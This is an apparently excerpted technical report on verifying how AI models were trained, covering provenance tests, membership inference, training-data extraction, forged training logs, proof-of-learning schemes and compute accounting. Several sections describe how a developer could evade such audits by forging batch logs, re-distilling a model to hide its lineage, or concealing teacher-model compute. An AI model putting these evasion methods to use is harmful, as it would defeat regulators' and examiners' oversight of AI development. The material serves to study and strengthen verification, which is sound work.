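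Kuditipudi and colleagues found that the output-based provenance test of Nikolic and colleagues falsely indicated that one of two Pythia models was derived from the other, with a p-value of about 10^−5. EleutherAI had trained the two models separately, one on the ordinary Pile and one on the version without duplicates.

The training-order test requires the order of the reference model's training data but not its weights. A company could therefore test whether a rival's model came from its own closed model, without handing over the weights. The company must have fixed its record of the order before the rival's model appeared. Otherwise, it could forge a match by sorting the texts by the probability the rival's model assigns to each.

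A match also doesn't prove that the suspect model inherited weights. Pythia models of different sizes were trained on the same data in the same order, and the test links each one to that order even though they started from separate random weights. Comparing weights can resolve such cases.

The test is much weaker when the examiner has only text from the suspect model. One version counts phrases that the text shares with different parts of the training data. For an unmodified Pythia checkpoint, it needed 19.2 million tokens to reach a median p-value of 0.0003. After 43% more training, the median was 0.29, which is no evidence. Another version retrains copies of the reference model on reshuffled data. It needed only 320 tokens to identify a tiny unmodified model, but failed once fine-tuning had used 1% as many documents as the original training.

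### Extracting long passages

A model will sometimes reproduce a text it was trained on. In the usual test, the examiner gives the model 50 tokens from a document and checks whether its most likely continuation matches the next 50 exactly. A model that wasn't trained on the document is unlikely to do this with an unusual passage. Even if it gave each correct token a probability of one half, it would write all 50 only once in about 10^15 attempts.

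In 2025, Cooper and colleagues extracted memorized pieces of copyrighted books from open-weight models. Zhang, Das and colleagues consider extraction sound evidence of training on a passage if the passage is long and hard to guess and the prompt doesn't give it away. A model's ability to summarize a book is much weaker evidence. Some writers who sued OpenAI pointed out that ChatGPT could summarize their books, but it may have learned the plots from Wikipedia.

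Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, found that models mostly memorize predictable passages that compress well, so the easiest passages to extract tend to be the least convincing evidence of what a model was trained on. A famous passage may also have reached the model through quotations, so extracting it doesn't prove that the developer used the whole book.

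Failure to extract a text is very weak evidence that it wasn't in the training data. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be training data in Hayes and colleagues' experiment, 713 were in the training data, but none could realistically be extracted. Extracting the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. Borkar and colleagues trained Pythia, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 models on the same data and found no overlap between the passages that the three families memorized.

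### What survives fine-tuning and re-distillation

Further training weakens the traces of individual texts. Hayes and colleagues found that texts seen late in training were generally easier to identify, so an examiner has the best chance with data from the final stages. Planted strings should fade too, though an owner can compensate by planting more.

A re-distilled student may never have seen its teacher's training texts, but it can still carry signs of them. Jagielski and colleagues trained small teachers on one set of data and students on another, then ran LiRA, a membership inference attack, on the students. The attack was less accurate on average than on the teachers, but almost as accurate for some examples. For the 5% of examples that distillation protected least, the attack's accuracy fell by less than 8 percentage points on images and less than 5 on two sets of records.

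The teacher's answers about other examples carry the information. In one case, the attack determined with 73% accuracy whether a picture of a red parrot had been in the teacher's data, using only predictions for ten other pictures. Most of those pictures showed no birds but had similar red colours, which the teacher had learned to treat as slightly bird-like.

Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues found the same kind of leak in language models. They fine-tuned teachers on 5,500 instructions and students on a separate 5,500. Attacks on the students identified the teachers' data with AUCs between 0.64 and 0.83, depending on the distillation method. These figures are probably too optimistic for a real re-distillation, because the students started from pretrained weights and the teachers had memorized their small datasets so well that direct attacks on them often had AUCs above 0.9.

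Exact passages are much less likely to survive. In Borkar and colleagues' main experiment, the teacher had memorized 1,955 passages that a model of the student's size did not memorize in ordinary training. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities inherited only 18 of them. In a similar comparison, a student trained on the teacher's text inherited 50, presumably because the teacher had written those passages out. Both students' training used documents from the teacher's training data, either whole or as prompts, which is an advantage a re-distilled model might not have.

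A planted string should disappear in re-distillation unless the teacher outputs it or the developer reuses the original pages. The training-order signal might pass to a student, because the student's probabilities depend on the teacher's. But all the derived models that Kuditipudi and colleagues tested had inherited weights, so their results don't show whether it does.

These leaks make a positive result harder to interpret. If a student model shows signs of having learned from a novel, its developer may have trained it on the novel or may only have used a teacher model trained on it. A developer could therefore declare its own training text truthfully and still fail a membership test. The examiner would have found an omission in the declaration, but the omission might be a teacher rather than data.

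### Recovering data from the weights

All these tests require the examiner to have a particular text in mind. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts instead from a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. It uses gradients to select, from a large public collection, the texts that best account for the change in weights.

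On a news classification task, a new model trained on the selected texts reached 80% accuracy, compared with 65% for randomly selected data and 88% for the expert benchmark. For a model fine-tuned on web documents, the method reduced perplexity from 3.3 to 2.3, close to the benchmark of 2.0. These results show that the selected texts have much the same training effect as the real ones, but not that the developer used them. An examiner could treat them as candidates and then test whether they were in the training data.

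Unlike tests on outputs, subtracting the old weights from the new ones is vulnerable to disguise. If a developer has reordered the hidden units, the difference is mostly due to the reordering, though the examiner can fix that by matching the units first. A rotation of the residual stream is harder to undo because the examiner has to estimate it from weights that fine-tuning has also changed. A small error in the estimate could alter the difference as much as light fine-tuning does.

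In re-distillation, the student starts from random weights. Unless the developer kept those weights, the examiner has no earlier model to subtract and cannot apply the method.

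## Whether several histories can fit the same weights

Traces of a novel in a model may come from the book itself or only from a teacher model. When the evidence fits more than one origin, this is called underdetermination. A developer could defend a false declaration by arguing that the weights fit the declared history as well as any other.

Many training histories can lead to the same final weights, so an examiner can't always work backwards to a single one. This is true even though training with the same starting weights, batches of text and settings always produces the same final weights, apart from rounding differences.

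Different training histories must sometimes produce the same weights, because there are far more plausible training texts than possible weight files. A file of 7 billion weights at 16 bits each holds 1.12×10^11 bits, so there are at most 2^(1.12×10^11) such files. If each of 2 trillion training tokens adds 2 bits of information that the earlier text did not supply, there are about 2^(4×10^12) plausible training texts, and almost every text must share its file with others. Models also store less than their files could hold. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random data, which a model can only memorize, and estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per weight. For 7 billion weights that is 2.5×10^10 bits, or 0.6% of the information in the text.

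The count doesn't identify any of the alternatives. It also gives no reason to think that the texts sharing a file differ on the point the examiner cares about, such as whether they include a particular book.

### Three senses of the claim

Exact coincidence means that two histories produce the same file, bit for bit, so no test of the weights can tell them apart. For example, if two newspapers printed an identical article, the weights can't show which copy the developer used. Nor can they show whether the developer abandoned three training runs before the successful one or succeeded on the first.

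Two training histories are statistically indistinguishable when they produce different files but the available tests give the same spread of results for both. For example, the exact permutation test can't distinguish a re-distilled student from an unrelated model. This ambiguity depends on the tests, so a better one may resolve it. A watermark can expose a student that every lineage test misses.

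Sometimes several histories remain possible, but the answer to the examiner's question is the same under all of them. Nobody can recover the exact batches behind Llemma from its weights, but any credible history must include Llama 2's weights. Uncertainty about the training data does not weaken that finding, because Zhu and colleagues' exact test is valid for any training data.

### The forging argument

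The best-known argument that different training histories can produce the same or nearly the same weights comes from research on unlearning, where a company must show that it has removed somebody's data from a model. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) compares training to building a Lego castle with bricks borrowed from friends. Suppose two friends lent identical bricks and the builder used only one of them. If one friend wants a brick back, the builder can return the unused one and leave the castle intact, because the same castle could have been built without that friend's brick.

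Each training step updates the weights using the average gradient over a batch, and different batches can have nearly the same average. Suppose a developer has logged every intermediate checkpoint and the batch that led to the next one. The developer could edit the log to replace each batch containing a disputed example with another that would have produced almost the same update. The forged log would then describe a history without the example, even though the weights had not changed.

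Thudi and colleagues prove that such substitutes exist when batches are large enough. Let σ² be the variance of the update from a single example, summed over all the weights. For a batch of b examples drawn independently, the probability that the update lies more than ε from its mean is at most

σ² / (bε²)

Two updates within ε of the mean are within 2ε of each other. With σ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 10% for a batch of 1,000 and 0.1% for a batch of 100,000. The theorem assumes that the developer can enlarge the batches and draw new examples without limit. In a small experiment on handwritten digits with batches of 1,000, Thudi and colleagues found substitutes whose updates differed from the originals by about 10^−6. They conclude that no property of the weights proves unlearning, so an auditor can verify it only by examining the process.

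*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) describes how a developer could dispute a membership inference, the claim that a model was trained on a particular example. The developer forges a training log that omits the example, as evidence that the same model could have arisen without it. The refutation counts as valid if the forged log leads to nearly the same weights and to the same results on standard membership tests. The paper reports valid refutations for at least 98.8% of the training examples in a set of handwritten digits and 87.8% in a set of small photographs.

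The method fails for unusual examples. In logistic regression, a simple classifier, the gradient for an example x with label y is

(p − y)x

where p is the predicted probability. Suppose the disputed example is the only one with a nonzero third coordinate. No other example can then move the third weight, so no substitute gives the same update. Kong and colleagues prove a general version of this for batches of one example. Something similar happens in a language model with separate input and output matrices, where the gradient for a token's input embedding is zero unless the token appears in the batch. Planted random strings should be hard to explain away for the same reason, because they are unlike anything else in the data.

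A forged log also proves only that the weights could have arisen without the disputed text. An examiner needs to know how much less likely the weights would have been without that text than with it. The substitute batches hardly affect that comparison, because the developer found them by searching after training.

### How exact a forgery has to be

*Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues, 2023) is the main reply to Thudi and colleagues. It gives conditions, quick to check on a real checkpoint, under which no other set of the available examples produces exactly the same update. Every checkpoint sampled met the conditions, including some that the earlier method had classed as forgeable. The two results conflict because Thudi and colleagues' definition of forgery allows a small error at each step. Baluta and colleagues allow none, because they found that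 small errors grow during training into clearly different final models.

An examiner can require zero error only when using the developer's original hardware and software. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues measured how much honest recomputation varies in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024). With deterministic settings on the same graphics card, the error was zero. Between two different cards, it reached about 10^−6, so an examiner who allowed only 10^−8 would have rejected an honest developer.

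They then compared honest errors with those of existing forgeries, for three number formats.

| Number format | Largest honest error | Forgery of a whole batch |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | about 10^−6 | at least 10,000 times larger |
| float16 | about 7×10^−5 | at least 10,000 times larger |
| bfloat16 | about 6×10^−4 | about 100 times larger |

On these figures, an examiner who can recompute the steps would easily detect the replacement of whole batches. Replacing one example in a batch of 100 is harder to detect. In bfloat16, the forged error from such a replacement varied a lot during training and was sometimes no larger than the honest error. This matters for language models, which developers often train in bfloat16 with very large batches. A batch of 4 million tokens holds about 1,000 passages of 4,000 tokens, so one disputed passage is about a thousandth of the batch. But the largest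 network that Suliman and colleagues tested had only 5.7 million weights, so the errors for a large language model could be quite different.

They also asked whether an exact forgery is possible if the developer can invent new examples. For a fully connected network and a batch of one, they prove that it isn't. For larger batches, infinitely many substitutes exist if

db > d₁(d + b)

where d is the number of inputs, b the batch size and d₁ the width of the first hidden layer. With 32 images of 784 pixels and 8 hidden units, the left side is 25,088 and the right side 6,528, so substitutes exist. With 100 hidden units the right side is 81,600, and the theorem no longer promises any. Even where substitutes exist, their pixel values may be fractions or lie outside the permitted range. Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding a valid substitute is computationally infeasible. Text poses a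 similar difficulty, because a batch must consist of whole tokens.

Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, calculate how rare approximate substitutes are. Under their assumptions, the volume of the set of examples that match a gradient to within ε shrinks like ε^((d−r)/2), where d is the number of dimensions of the data and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. If d − r is 20, a tolerance ten times tighter makes the set 10 billion times smaller. A forger would therefore need very unusual data, which an auditor could look for. But rarity under random sampling protects less well against a forger who searches for such data deliberately. Dixit and colleagues also prove that a substitution's effect stays small when the loss is a simple bowl shape, but this case is probably a poor guide to language models, because Baluta and colleagues saw errors grow in neural networks.

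These replies mostly help an examiner who has checkpoints and can recompute the steps between them. An examiner with only the finished weights has no steps to recompute, so the developer doesn't need to forge anything.

### What the finished weights leave open

*No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) studied this harder case in small two-layer classifiers. After long enough training, such a network's weights are approximately a weighted sum of gradients from the training examples closest to the decision boundary. Some methods for reconstructing training data search for examples that satisfy this relationship.

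The equation has infinitely many solutions. If an example has a weight of 1 and one of its coordinates is 3, two examples with weights of ½ each and coordinates of 2 and 4 can replace it. The weighted average is still 3, and the sum of the gradients doesn't change as long as the same hidden units are active. If the real data don't vary in every direction, the false examples can lie arbitrarily far from the real ones. *Training Data Reconstruction* (2024) also warns that realistic-looking reconstructions may not be real training examples.

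This result is closer to statistical indistinguishability than to exact coincidence. The false examples satisfy the equation, but a developer who trained on them might end up with different weights. Refael and colleagues also found that reconstruction works better when the searcher knows something about the data, such as the permitted range of pixel values. An examiner of a language model usually knows much more, and often only needs to check whether the developer used one particular book.

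The proof of the forging theorem concerns specially enlarged datasets, though Thudi and colleagues write more broadly that logs "carry no information of what dataset was used". Finished language models do carry information about their training data, and the training-order test in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* used it to expose a mislabelled Pythia model. The test doesn't need the complete training order, so a developer who wants to keep most of the data secret could disclose only the relative order of the Wikipedia articles, for example, and an outsider could run the test on those.

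### Why a clean result is weaker than a positive one

Even if every training history produced a different file, a test could still fail to tell two histories apart. The value of a test result then depends on how many violators use a disguise that works.

Suppose a licence forbids building on a model, either by copying its weights or by training a student on its outputs. Of the models to be tested, 10% violate the licence, and half of those that do are students. A lineage test flags 99% of plain copies but only 1% of students, the same rate as for innocent models.

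Of 1,000 models, 50 are plain copies and 50 are students, so 100 are violations. On average, the test flags 49.5 of the copies, 0.5 of the students and 9 of the 900 other models. Of the 59 flagged models, 50 are violations, so a flag raises the probability of a violation from 10% to about 85%. Of the 941 models that pass, 50 are violations, so a pass only lowers the probability to about 5%.

If every violator re-distills, the test flags 1 of the 100 violations and 9 of the 900 innocent models. Violations then make up one in ten of both the flagged models and those that pass, so the result doesn't help the examiner identify them.

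| Share of violators who re-distill | Probability of violation after a positive result | Probability after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 91% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 85% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 55% | 9.1% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

As more violators re-distill, clean results lose their value much sooner than positive ones. If only a tenth of violators do so, a positive result is almost as informative as before, but a clean result leaves about eleven times as much suspicion.

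A lower false positive rate would not make a clean result more reliable. If the test flagged only one in a million innocent models, and students at the same rate, a positive result in the half-and-half case would be practically conclusive. A clean result would still leave a 5% probability of violation, because the 50 students would still pass. The tiny p-values of lineage tests therefore make only positive results more convincing.

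The examiner also doesn't know what share of violators re-distill, and testing may change that share. Once developers know that examiners check for copied weights, those who still want to break the licence have more reason to re-distill. Detection rates measured on undisguised models are then too high.

### Whether the weakness is fundamental

The best argument that the problem is fundamental is that a developer who knows the test before releasing the model can choose a history, or a disguise, that the test doesn't detect. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) found a related problem in cryptographic certificates for models. Most of the protocols it examined either did not specify when the developer would see the audit data or trusted the developer's data or model. A developer who sees the audit data before committing to a model can prepare for the audit. Publishing a new test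 doesn't end the problem, because the next developer can prepare for that test too. Thudi and colleagues expect this kind of arms race between forgers and verifiers.

A developer can't revise weights that other people have already downloaded. Examiners can test those weights with methods that did not exist at the time of release, as happened with the leaked Miqu-70B, so a developer who publishes weights has to guess which tests people will invent later. Developers who keep their weights private until an inspection don't face this risk unless the examiner also keeps some of the tests private.

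In practice, an examiner can also often establish a model's lineage beyond reasonable doubt. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes techniques that researchers have used to reconstruct a family tree of models from weights alone. The mere possibility of other histories is no reason to doubt a strong match. A doubter would have to name a specific alternative, such as a shared ancestor or a shared random seed, which the examiner could then investigate.

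An alternative history could be a fabricated training record that starts from random weights and ends at somebody else's finished model. Suliman and colleagues review attempts to construct such records. The existing fabrications rely on near-zero updates, which an examiner could notice, and they tend to fail when the examiner checks shorter stretches of training. It is an open question whether anyone could fabricate a record with ordinary-looking updates.

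Re-distilling a model to disguise its history could also take roughly 13% of the original compute and still produce a weaker model. If every violator evades a test this way, the test gives the examiner no evidence about a particular suspect, but it still forces all of them to re-distill, which some will not have the resources to do.

A violator may also have to defeat several tests. Suppose the examiner adds a behavioural test that flags 40% of violators of either kind and 1% of innocent models, with errors unrelated to those of the lineage test. If half of the violators re-distill, a model that passes both tests has a 3.3% probability of being a violator, compared with 5.3% after passing the lineage test alone. If all of them re-distill, the second test lowers the probability from 10% to 6.3%. The improvement is modest, and it would be smaller if the same disguise defeated both tests.

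These arguments apply very differently to the four claims in a declaration.

| Claim | What supports fundamental weakness | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Lineage | a copy altered in an unlisted way might pass | a match is close to conclusive |
| Data | substitutes may exist for a single ordinary text | planted strings, long passages and training order leave distinctive traces |
| Amount of compute | a doubled token count may leave no measurable sign, and abandoned runs leave none | the model's abilities may reveal a large understatement |
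| Procedure | different methods can leave similar changes in the weights | the order of the data can leave a trace |

There is little reason to think that evidence of lineage is fundamentally weak. Forging changes the list of batches but keeps the starting weights, so it doesn't affect a claim about lineage. Re-distillation makes the claimed lineage true rather than hiding a false one, and the hidden teacher is a matter of data or compute. An examiner may still miss a copy that was altered in an unknown way, so failing to find a match doesn't prove that a model is independent.

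The case that several histories can fit the same weights is much stronger for compute. Forging doesn't change the number of training steps, but even without forging, an examiner can't reliably distinguish 2 trillion training tokens from 4 trillion by any known sign. These histories are statistically indistinguishable, so a better test might separate them. Much the same is true of training procedure. For instance, sparse changes to the weights don't prove that a developer used reinforcement learning.

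Zhang, Das and colleagues accept planted strings, watermarks and extracted passages as sound evidence that a developer trained on particular data. Proving that a developer did not use an ordinary text is much harder, because models trained with and without it might look almost the same. Such proof requires evidence from the training run itself, which the method in *Training Witnesses* (2026) is designed to supply.

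## Records that narrow the possible histories

Evidence about the training run has to come from the developer, who could invent it. It is more convincing if the developer committed to it before knowing how the run would end or what anyone would check. The usual way to do this is to publish a hash, a short string that a program computes from a file. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and in practice nobody can find a second file with the same hash. A developer can therefore publish dated hashes during training, keep the files private and hand them over later.

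An examiner can ask for four records. The most complete is the training transcript, which contains the data in order, the settings, the code and the checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training).

| Record | Freedom it takes from a dishonest developer | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Committed random seed | choosing starting weights to suit the finished model | everything after the start |
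| Hashed, dated checkpoints | inventing intermediate weights afterwards | which text led from one checkpoint to the next |
| Committed data order | swapping batches afterwards, as in the forging argument | whether training followed that order |
| Full transcript | describing steps that would not produce the checkpoints | other training runs |

Dated hashes can also help settle who copied whom, which a lineage match can't do. The logs Upstage showed in the Solar Open dispute would be much stronger evidence if they matched hashes published during training.

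### Re-running parts of the training

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, designed a way for a developer to prove that it had done the work of training a model:

1. The developer saves the weights every k steps and records the settings, the examples in each batch and hashes of those examples.
2. It encrypts this record for the examiner, signs it and publishes it with a date.
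3. The examiner checks the starting weights. If the developer says they were random, a statistical test compares them with the declared distribution. If they came from another model, that model needs its own proof.
4. The examiner measures how far the weights moved between neighbouring checkpoints and selects the largest moves in each pass through the data, where a fabrication should be easiest to detect.
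5. For each selected segment, the examiner loads the earlier checkpoint, repeats the k steps and checks that the result is close enough to the later checkpoint.

Re-running the whole training from start to finish doesn't reproduce the original model, because tiny hardware differences accumulate. Jia and colleagues trained a small image classifier twice with the same starting weights and batches, and the two results were 0.955 times as far apart as two independently trained models. When they compared the runs one step at a time, the figure was 0.001. Saving a checkpoint once per pass through the data, as many developers already do, kept the difference well below the distance between independent models.

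The test in step 3 is sensitive enough that it rejected one classifier's weights after an average of seven training steps, when accuracy was barely above guessing. But it could also reject honest developers' records, because Jia and colleagues fail a record if any layer has a p-value below 0.01. A language model with 32 layers and seven matrices in each requires 224 tests, so this rule would reject truly random weights nearly 90% of the time. The examiner can divide the threshold by the number of tests or, better, ask for the seed, regenerate the starting weights and compare them directly.

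### Tying the weights to the declared data

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reports that researchers later found ways to produce, with little compute, false proofs that passed the original checks. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) responded with a stricter scheme, proof-of-training-data. It assumes that a dishonest developer knows the true transcript and may use more compute to produce a false one than the original training took.

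The developer first computes the random seed from the data:

seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r)

H is a hash function, d₁ to dₙ are the training texts, and r is a 32-bit number that the developer chooses, which lets it repeat an experiment with a different seed. The seed determines the starting weights, the order of the texts and which texts the developer must hold out of training. Changing one letter of one text changes all three. A developer therefore can't design a text to push the weights in a chosen direction, because it must fix the text before it knows what the weights will be when training reaches that text. Choi and colleagues conclude that this also rules out the forged logs of Kong and colleagues, but they argue only informally that nobody could search for a seed that leads to chosen final weights.

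The examiner recomputes the seed, checks the first and last checkpoints, and then tests every segment between checkpoints for brief overfitting. A model does slightly better on text it has just seen than on similar text it has never seen, and this advantage fades as training continues. For a text d and weights W, the advantage is

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out texts − loss on d

For each sampled text d, the examiner measures how much M rises between the checkpoints before and after the segment in which the developer says it trained on d. If the declared order is wrong, about half the texts sampled from a segment should show a rise above the median for the whole training set. If 65 of 100 do, the p-value is about 0.002, and pooling segments can make it much smaller.

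A similar calculation gives an upper limit on how much declared text the developer could have skipped. Skipped texts should behave like held-out ones, so about 10% of them should fall within the lowest tenth of held-out rises. If the developer skipped a share κ of a segment, at least κ × 10% of that segment should therefore fall in this range. If only 2% does, κ can't be much more than 20%.

These tests need the loss on four samples, each the size of 1% of the training data. Computing a loss takes about a third of the compute of training on the same text, so the total is 4 × 1% × ⅓, or 1.3% of the original training compute. The examiner also re-runs any suspicious segments and some random ones. For each, the error is

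‖Ŵ − W‖ / ½(‖Ŵ − V‖ + ‖W − V‖)

where V is the earlier checkpoint, W the declared later one and Ŵ the result of the re-run. This compares the mismatch with the distance the weights moved during the segment.

### Which false transcripts the tests caught

Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, with 124 million weights, on 8.8 billion tokens and saved 18 checkpoints. On average, the model overfitted most to each segment of training text at the checkpoint immediately after that segment. They found the same pattern in Pythia models, and it was clearer in larger ones. Near the end of training, it was weak in the smallest model, with 70 million weights, but still clear in the 1-billion-weight model.

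They then simulated four kinds of false transcript:

| False transcript | What exposed it |
|---|---|
| Two runs presented as one | a jump in the weights, and no lasting overfitting to the earlier text |
| Artificial checkpoints between real ones | no overfitting to the text declared for them |
| Undeclared text added to a segment | an unusually large change in the weights, then a mismatch on re-running |
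| Declared text skipped | too many texts in the lowest tenth |

The overfitting test can't detect added text because the examiner doesn't have that text to test. Re-running the training segment did detect it, both when the segment contained 50% more text of the same kind and when it contained 5% more text from a different source, GitHub. The test for skipped text distinguished a 5% omission from none in GPT-2, but gave only a loose limit on how much was skipped for the smallest Pythia model. Choi and colleagues did not publish an overall false positive rate for honest developers.

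The tests would miss a modest amount of text added to a few segments, so even a full transcript can't prove that a developer left out a particular book. They also miss small direct edits to the weights. The seed scheme does not cover reinforcement learning, where the data don't exist until the model produces them.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues add in their 2025 RAND working paper, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, that the tests were not explicitly designed to catch training code written to deceive a re-run, though they might. They list detecting such code and data as an open problem. Measurements by Suliman and colleagues (2024) also suggest that re-running in bfloat16 can miss the replacement of a single example.

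Records are much more useful for checking the amount of training. Suppose the developer of the 7-billion-weight model declares 2 trillion tokens but used 4 trillion. No known test of the finished weights can reliably detect the difference. If the extra text was spread through every segment, re-running any one segment should expose it. If it was confined to a tenth of the segments, re-running 22 random segments would include an affected one 90% of the time. If the training run is divided into 500 segments, the 22 re-runs and the overfitting tests together take about 6% of the original compute, or roughly three hours on a thousand H100 chips.

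### When a true transcript omits the teacher

A re-distilled student can pass all these tests with a truthful transcript. Its training started from the declared seed and used the declared text in the declared order, so every re-run will match. A transcript would reveal training on a teacher's probabilities, but it wouldn't reveal that a teacher wrote the training text, because the calculation doesn't depend on who wrote it. Shavit notes more generally that disclosing transcripts doesn't prove a company trained no other models.

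Compute accounting addresses this by checking whether the declared work explains everything a site's chips did. Suppose the developer trained the 70-billion-weight teacher from the re-distillation example on a thousand H100s, then distilled it on the same chips. At the speed used earlier, training the teacher takes 150 days, running it to score the text takes 5 days, and training the student takes 15 days. A developer who declares only the student's training has explained 15 of the 170 days.

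In one version of the method, Baker and colleagues calculate

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilization)

Utilization is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a job achieves. To pass off all 170 days as the student's training, the developer would have to claim that the chips ran at less than a tenth of their normal speed. Smaller gaps are harder to judge, because utilization can range from below 1% to around 90% depending on the job. If an examiner accepts 20% for work that could have run at 40%, half of the chip-hours could have gone to something else. Measurements of electricity use can narrow the range, but converting them into a number of operations is an unsolved problem.

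The method also works only for chips and dates that the accounts cover. If the teacher was somebody else's model and the developer ran it on site, only the 5 days of scoring would be missing. If the developer bought the teacher's text from outside, no chip-hours would be missing. For that case, Baker and colleagues suggest tracing a random sample of the training data to its origin, including the program that generated any synthetic text. They warn that the declared origins may be compromised.

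### What is feasible without new chips

Keeping seeds, hashes, checkpoints and a fixed data order requires only software and storage. Re-running segments of training also requires hardware that can reproduce the developer's steps and a way to protect the developer's secrets. Shavit proposes re-running them on a cluster that both sides trust and that is cut off from outside networks. The developer gives the examiner only hashes and brings the data and weights into the cluster for the test.

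| Measure | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Seeds, hashes, checkpoints and data order | changes to software, and storage |
| Site inspections, interviews and whistleblower programmes | access and legal protection |
| Confidential re-running | a cluster that both sides trust |
| Compute accounting with power meters | sensors added to existing sites, and better methods of analysis |
| Chips that log their own work | secure chips, which may mean replacing existing ones |

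In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that most of the mechanisms they reviewed needed years of research, though inspectors could start counting chips immediately. They argued that greater physical access can often make up for missing technology. A regulator examining a company in its own jurisdiction may therefore be able to do more now than a treaty body dealing with a hostile state.

In Shavit's own design, each chip would save a hash of the part of a model in its memory at random times, and the owner would have to supply a transcript that explains it. An undeclared teacher would leave hashes with no matching transcript. He calculates that at a company with 100,000 H100s, inspectors would need to check about 3,000 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run of at least 5.1×10^24 operations within a month of its end. The teacher's run is larger than that.

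Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current or next-generation chips could withstand a determined state. They estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. Separate sensors avoid that expense, but the most capable devices for recording traffic between chips would require redesigning the hardware around them.

### Costs for honest and dishonest developers

Storing checkpoints is cheap for an honest developer. With weights and optimizer values in 32-bit numbers, each checkpoint of the 7-billion-weight model takes 84 gigabytes, so 500 of them take 42 terabytes. The confidentiality risk may matter more than the storage cost. A developer who kept no records can't create dated ones afterwards, so missing records are weak evidence of dishonesty unless a rule required them in advance.

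Finer-grained records take much more time and storage. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTune, a system for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model they can't inspect. The company divides the run into blocks, each covering a few layers for a few steps, and commits to hashes of the values at the edges of each block. Later the customer picks blocks at random, and a protected area of the company's processor recomputes them. If the company tampered with 100 of 1,000 blocks, checking ten would detect it about 65% of the time.

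With AFTune, training took 11–28% longer for Qwen3-14B and 18–36% longer for Llama 3.1 8B. Training the Llama model on 2,048 samples required at least 131 gigabytes of records. At that rate, a pretraining run on 500 million passages would produce about 32 petabytes, so the design suits fine-tuning better than pretraining. Shavit expects developers to accept a 1% overhead much more readily than one of 20%.

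A dishonest developer has to prepare a false transcript before knowing which segments the examiner will re-run, and the examiner can keep some of the tests secret. The developer can avoid the risk of being caught by these checks by submitting a true transcript for a re-distilled student, but then has to keep the teacher out of the site's records. In the example, the developer would have to hide 155 days of work by a thousand chips from inspectors and the site's own staff, and keep it from showing up in electricity meter readings.
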